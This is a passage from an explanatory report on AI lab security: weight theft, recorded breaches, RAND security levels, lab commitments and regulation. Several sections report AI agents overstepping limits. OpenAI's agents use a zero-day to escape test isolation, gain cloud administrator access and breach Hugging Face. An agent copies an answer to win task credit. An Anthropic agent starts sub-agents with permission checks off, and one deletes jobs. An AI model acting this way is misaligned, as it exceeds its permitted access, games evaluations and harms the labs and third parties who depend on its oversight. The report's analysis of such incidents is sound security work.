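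Labs also rely on measures that affect people's motives, such as background checks, colleagues who report worrying behaviour, and the threat of prosecution. None of these works on an AI agent. The nearest equivalent to a background check is to examine how the lab trained it. OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the problem, because it rewarded some models after they used methods it had not intended. In one case, an agent exploited a flaw to access a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and received credit for completing the task.

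Multi-party authorisation also needs rethinking, because it depends on the approver judging a request independently, and two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake or pursue the same goal. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the company's testing infrastructure. A human approver would be more independent but much too slow for routine actions. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, or about one every ten seconds if spread evenly over a weekend. People can realistically approve only the rare actions that matter most, such as copying the weights or giving an agent new permissions.

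In other respects, agents are easier to control than employees. A lab can record everything an agent does, limit its access to a single folder for an hour, and shut it down without having to prove misconduct. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Least privilege and short-lived credentials suit agents well, and a hardware limit on outgoing data applies to agents as much as to people. The main drawback is slower research, which OpenAI accepted when it tightened its controls. Other labs may be reluctant to do the same, because much of an agent's value comes from working quickly with broad access.

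An agent can also be a risk when it does exactly what someone asks. In the Hacktron case, Codex had access to OpenAI's code because an employee had connected it, and it followed instructions from whoever controlled that employee's account. A lab can reduce this risk by giving an employee's agent fewer permissions than the employee and requiring a new login before the agent opens sensitive repositories.

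It's unclear how often agents would behave like this in ordinary work. OpenAI's test required the same skills that caused the trouble, and the company had removed safeguards that its public models have. But Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI said all its evidence pointed to agents fixated on passing a test. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents were trying to copy their own weights.

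### Has anyone stolen model weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That still seems to be true of frontier models a year later. The Hacktron researchers reached a repository that contained no weights, the Mythos group used a model without copying it, and Axios' summary of OpenAI's report mentions credentials and code but no weights. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately.

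The finding is no longer quite accurate for AI companies more generally. Intruders at Fireworks reached the incomplete weights of some customers' models, which was a theft of weights if they copied them. It's not clear whether they did, or whether "incomplete" means that training had not finished or that parts of the files were missing. The harm was probably smaller than it would be for a frontier model, because Fireworks specialises in models that anyone can download, so many of these weights were presumably adapted versions of public ones. But the case shows that a breach can expose weights even when the criminals were probably after something else.

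The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model, since a theft becomes public only if someone discovers and discloses it. Outsiders exposed several of the breaches above, but a spy who had copied a model would keep it secret. Wiz told DeepSeek about its database, Hacktron told OpenAI about its login system, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg about Mythos.

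Labs may also keep the breaches they discover secret, as OpenAI did in 2023. It did so because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, but it could have hidden a theft of model weights for the same reason. According to 张, OpenAI disclosed several earlier incidents in September 2026 and announced a new disclosure policy. That policy should make OpenAI's record more informative from now on, but when other labs report no breaches, it is still hard to tell whether they had any.

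An example shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that 90% of such thefts would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate only to about 18%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

The result depends on who the thief is. Criminals who stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or post it online. If only 30% of their thefts stayed secret, the same calculation would lower a 20% estimate of the chance of such a theft to 7%. The public record is therefore reasonably good evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but very weak evidence that states have not.

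### Which controls failed

The AI companies, like Microsoft, often applied security controls only partly. The clearest case of a defeated control is at OpenAI, where AI models used a zero-day to break the isolation of a test environment. Several of the other classifications are guesses, because the companies published little about how the intruders got in.

Suppliers played a larger part in these breaches than in the earlier cases at Google and Microsoft. The intruders got in through a training-data company, a contractor, a forum product and a cloud provider. A lab can't run security for all of these companies, but it can decide what each supplier's login can access. For instance, OpenAI could have prevented the forum's tokens from working on ChatGPT, even if the forum was poorly protected.

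| Incident | Way in | Most sensitive thing reached | Control and its state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not public | Staff discussions of its technology | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database open to the internet | Conversations and secret keys | Login: probably partly applied |
| Mercor, 2026 | Compromised open-source package | Data collected for three labs | Unknown |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Contractor's access | Use of a restricted model | Access limits: probably partly applied |
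| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Old flaw in forum software | Internal code | Patching: partly applied. Limits on where a token works: absent for the forum |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Customers' secrets | Least privilege: probably partly applied |
| Fireworks, 23–24 October 2026 | Cloud provider | Customers' datasets and possibly incomplete weights | Network separation: probably partly applied |
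| OpenAI's agents at OpenAI, July 2026 | Already inside | Administrator access to part of its cloud | Isolation: defeated by a zero-day. Patching and credential limits: partly applied |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaws in data processing | Production servers and private code | Separation of data processing from other systems: probably partly applied |

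## Could AI labs keep out a determined state?

Anthropic has acknowledged that its security would not reliably stop a capable state from stealing its model weights, and it believes no other frontier developer could reliably stop one either. RAND's two highest security levels describe the measures a lab would have to add. These measures are expensive and slow research, and experts disagree about whether even the full set would work.

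### How secure are the labs now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The coverage focused on Chinese hackers, but a lab below SL3 also can't be confident of stopping a major criminal group or a dishonest engineer.

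Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That makes the ratings less certain but not necessarily too low, since an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as safeguards. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, as out of scope for the company's current protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the ten controls that Anthropic reports for its model weights. Most of them, such as hardware keys and device checks, are standard practice at large technology firms. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies them.

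One incident in the risk report suggests that Anthropic might not notice a spy. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletions, which a state's hackers would try to avoid. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive machines.

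Anthropic also expects defence to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving faster than defences are. It notes that closing other ways to exploit its models, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

States recently gained another reason to break into AI labs. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A description of such a discovery might fill only a few pages, so limiting outgoing data would do almost nothing to protect it.

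### What have the labs promised?

Anthropic's current protections date from May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state.

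ASL-3 therefore covers some attacks by states. Midnight Blizzard's password guessing at Microsoft would arguably count as a broad technique, whereas Storm-0558's forged login tokens probably would not. But if a broad attack fails, a state that wants the weights badly enough can switch to a targeted one that the standard doesn't cover.

The LessWrong post also objects that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. It interprets Anthropic's commitment on corporate espionage as covering teams at the cloud companies that own the machines, and concludes that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Whether that is right depends on how well those companies restrict their own staff, which outsiders can't check. Confidential computing would help, since it is meant to keep the machine's owner from reading the weights.

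Anthropic restructured its commitments in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

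Anthropic's own promise is to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so it promises less security for these models than it believes the industry needs.

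Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is harder to compare because it lists types of control for its more dangerous models, such as strict access management and layered defences, without tying them to a class of attacker. None of these documents contains an unconditional promise to keep out a determined state.

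### What would SL4 and SL5 require?

RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles cannot protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. If that is right, AI labs cannot keep such a state out just by copying the security practices of large technology firms. The breaches at Google and Microsoft are consistent with RAND's view but don't prove it, because the state-backed groups behind them also benefited from gaps that ordinary good practice could have closed.

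SL4 and SL5 keep everything in SL3 and add measures that few ordinary companies would accept.

One defence is a limit on outgoing data enforced in hardware, which an intruder can't switch off by taking over the software. A link of one megabit per second can carry only about 11 GB a day, no matter who controls the computers at either end. The limit would also slow the lab's own transfers. Sending a 2 TB model to another data centre over that link would take about six months, so staff would have to carry it on guarded, encrypted drives or build a faster link and protect it just as strictly. Researchers used to copying models between groups of machines would lose most of that freedom.

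SL5 goes further and calls for completely isolated networks. An attacker would have to get a person or a device inside, or tamper with something the lab brings in, to reach the weights. Researchers could not work from home, and they could not download a software package, look up documentation or ask an outside AI assistant for help unless someone had checked the material and carried it in. Customers could not send questions to an isolated model, so a lab would have to keep its strongest models for internal use or protect the public copies less strictly.

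Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated networks. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running its usual work in them to measure the loss. The roadmap doesn't give a figure, and the company had put little work into the physical security to go with them. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

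Anthropic had postponed this project by four and a half months so that staff could work on many smaller improvements that it expected to do more for safety. It said that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". This is a reason to use standard practices even against states, since an isolated network is of little use if someone has left a copy of the weights on an ordinary server. Anthropic aims to finish most of the smaller improvements by July 2027, so by its own account it still has much basic work to do.

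The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To keep them independent, a lab would need separate products, accounts and perhaps teams for each. Layers also block legitimate work by mistake. If each one wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, two layers together refuse about 2% and eight refuse almost 8%, and someone has to sort out every refusal.

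The higher levels also limit a lab to suppliers it has vetted. This could have stopped some of the attacks that reached labs through contractors and open-source packages, if the vetting had found the weaknesses. The lab would have fewer tools to choose from and would wait longer for each one. It also can't replace every supplier it doubts, since very few companies make the most advanced AI chips.

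Finally, a lab at these levels puts security above availability, so it shuts down a suspicious system before investigating. Microsoft put availability first when it stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage, and OpenAI's staff did the same when they let a test continue after a monitoring alert in June 2026. Both decisions probably looked reasonable, because outages are costly and many alerts are false. A lab that followed the stricter rule would sometimes cut off paying customers, or halt a training run that had taken weeks, because of a false alarm.

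These measures mostly protect against theft, but a state might prefer to sabotage a model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began to sign all model output that passes between its internal systems to detect changes. Using the signatures, Anthropic has so far found one fault, which was very rare and harmless.

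### Would that be enough?

RAND's experts ranged from optimists who trusted SL3 against every attacker to pessimists who doubted that any system could hinder the strongest states. Both views are hard to test. A lab can hire a red team that behaves like a criminal group, but it can't hire a thousand specialists to spend years attacking it with methods known only to a few governments. The experts had probably seen different evidence, since most of the best-resourced state operations never become public. Someone who has worked in intelligence may know of attacks that are unknown to someone at an AI company.

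Optimists can point out that an SL3 lab lets nobody read the weights directly, keeps few copies and limits what its interfaces return. A state facing those obstacles may try something easier, such as questioning a former researcher or distilling the model through fake accounts. The lab would then keep its weights secure but might still lose its lead.

Pessimists can reply that a state has options no criminal has. It can order a supplier to plant a device, threaten an employee's relatives, or save up a separate zero-day for each layer. Organisations with far more experience of espionage than any AI lab have also been breached. In December 2026, hackers with links to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*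 (2026). But the case is only weak evidence about SL5, because sensitive networks aren't necessarily isolated or protected by anything like eight layers.

The disagreement matters less if the aim is to make theft expensive. In RAND's scheme, an operation of the second-highest class costs up to $10 million, far less than the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent training GPT-4. An operation of the highest class can cost up to $1 billion, about five times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A state that needed the larger operation might prefer to train its own model.

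This comparison is rough because the figures for both models are old, and frontier models now probably cost much more to train. A state that can't buy enough advanced chips may be unable to train a comparable model at any price. Even so, the most capable states mount the expensive operations against only a few targets. A lab that reached SL4 would still not be safe from them, but each attempt would use up some of their limited capacity for these operations.

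The experts also disagree about how few people should have access to the weights. Suppose a state has a 0.1% chance each year of recruiting or coercing any given employee. If 1,000 people can copy the weights, the state has a 63% chance of recruiting or coercing at least one of them that year. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 10%, and with 20, which is RAND's limit at SL3, it falls to 2%.

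The benefit of cutting the number of people with access further is less clear. A state that knows only five people have access can concentrate on those five, which raises the chance of recruiting each one. Rules that require two or three approvals also become hard to follow when one of the five is ill and another is on holiday, and researchers without access can't do some kinds of work on the model. Multi-party authorisation reduces the need for such small numbers, because a state would have to recruit more than one person.

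### Who could help the labs?

Labs have begun to hire people who know how foreign intelligence services work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for a team that watches for risks among its own staff, and its outside advisers include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

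The labs are also changing their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces", and separates visitor rooms from private meeting rooms. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures address routes of attack that hardware keys and patches don't. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more. It also warned that states might put pressure on employees after they join. An experienced counter-intelligence officer is more likely than a software engineer to recognise either threat. But hiring former officials doesn't give a company their agencies' powers, such as intercepting a foreign service's messages to learn whom it is trying to recruit.

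Mehta reports that Rosen therefore wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. This could be useful quite soon, since a lab that learned which supplier a foreign service was targeting could check that supplier first instead of treating hundreds as equally suspect. Government help may be essential for SL5. When it announced its revised policy in February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's view that this level was not yet possible.

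Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She told the Financial Times that labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She also sees a mismatch between their statements about the dangers of AI and their spending on cybersecurity. Her view and Rosen's are compatible, since a government could require labs to take the measures they can manage alone and help them with the rest.

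### Why might a lab not pay for it?

A lab that improves its security pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose SL4 would cost a lab $1 billion a year in spending and lost research, and would cut the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $3 billion, SL4 would save it an average of $300 million a year, so the lab would lose money by adopting it. If the thief's use of the model would cost other people another $20 billion, SL4 would save society as a whole an average of $2.3 billion a year.

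These numbers are invented, but a gap like this is plausible. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models don't seem to have hurt either company much, but those models were far less dangerous than today's. A lab whose stolen model caused a disaster might face lawsuits and lose its customers.

Competition makes the problem worse. According to Anthropic's 2026 policy, if one developer paused to add protections while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the field. And if a thief could take a similar model from a less secure rival, the careful lab's spending would do little to protect society.

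This argument is convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down, and it is weaker when one lab is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere. It also applies mainly to measures that seriously delay research. A lab can limit access to its weights or finish setting up monitoring on its sensitive machines without pausing development. The argument is stronger for isolated networks and eight layers. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* predicts that, by default, competition will keep taking priority over security.

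Rules that bind every lab would remove much of this disadvantage. Anthropic's policy says outside bodies should judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. It adds that companies under a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights and could concentrate on attackers outside the regime.

Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, but it doesn't set a minimum security level. Developers must report certain serious incidents to California, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its model might therefore have no duty under this law to report it.

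In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which would include any unauthorised exfiltration or malicious modification of a covered model's weights. Reports of these incidents would give governments a much better idea of how often states succeed in stealing weights, but would leave out thefts that the labs don't detect.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity. Companies can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply, and those that sign must specify the attackers their security should stop. The list must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. A lab that expects state attackers, as Anthropic's stock market filing suggests it does, would have difficulty justifying leaving them out. But the Code doesn't require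 SL4, so a company can sign it without adopting the measures that RAND considers necessary against capable states.
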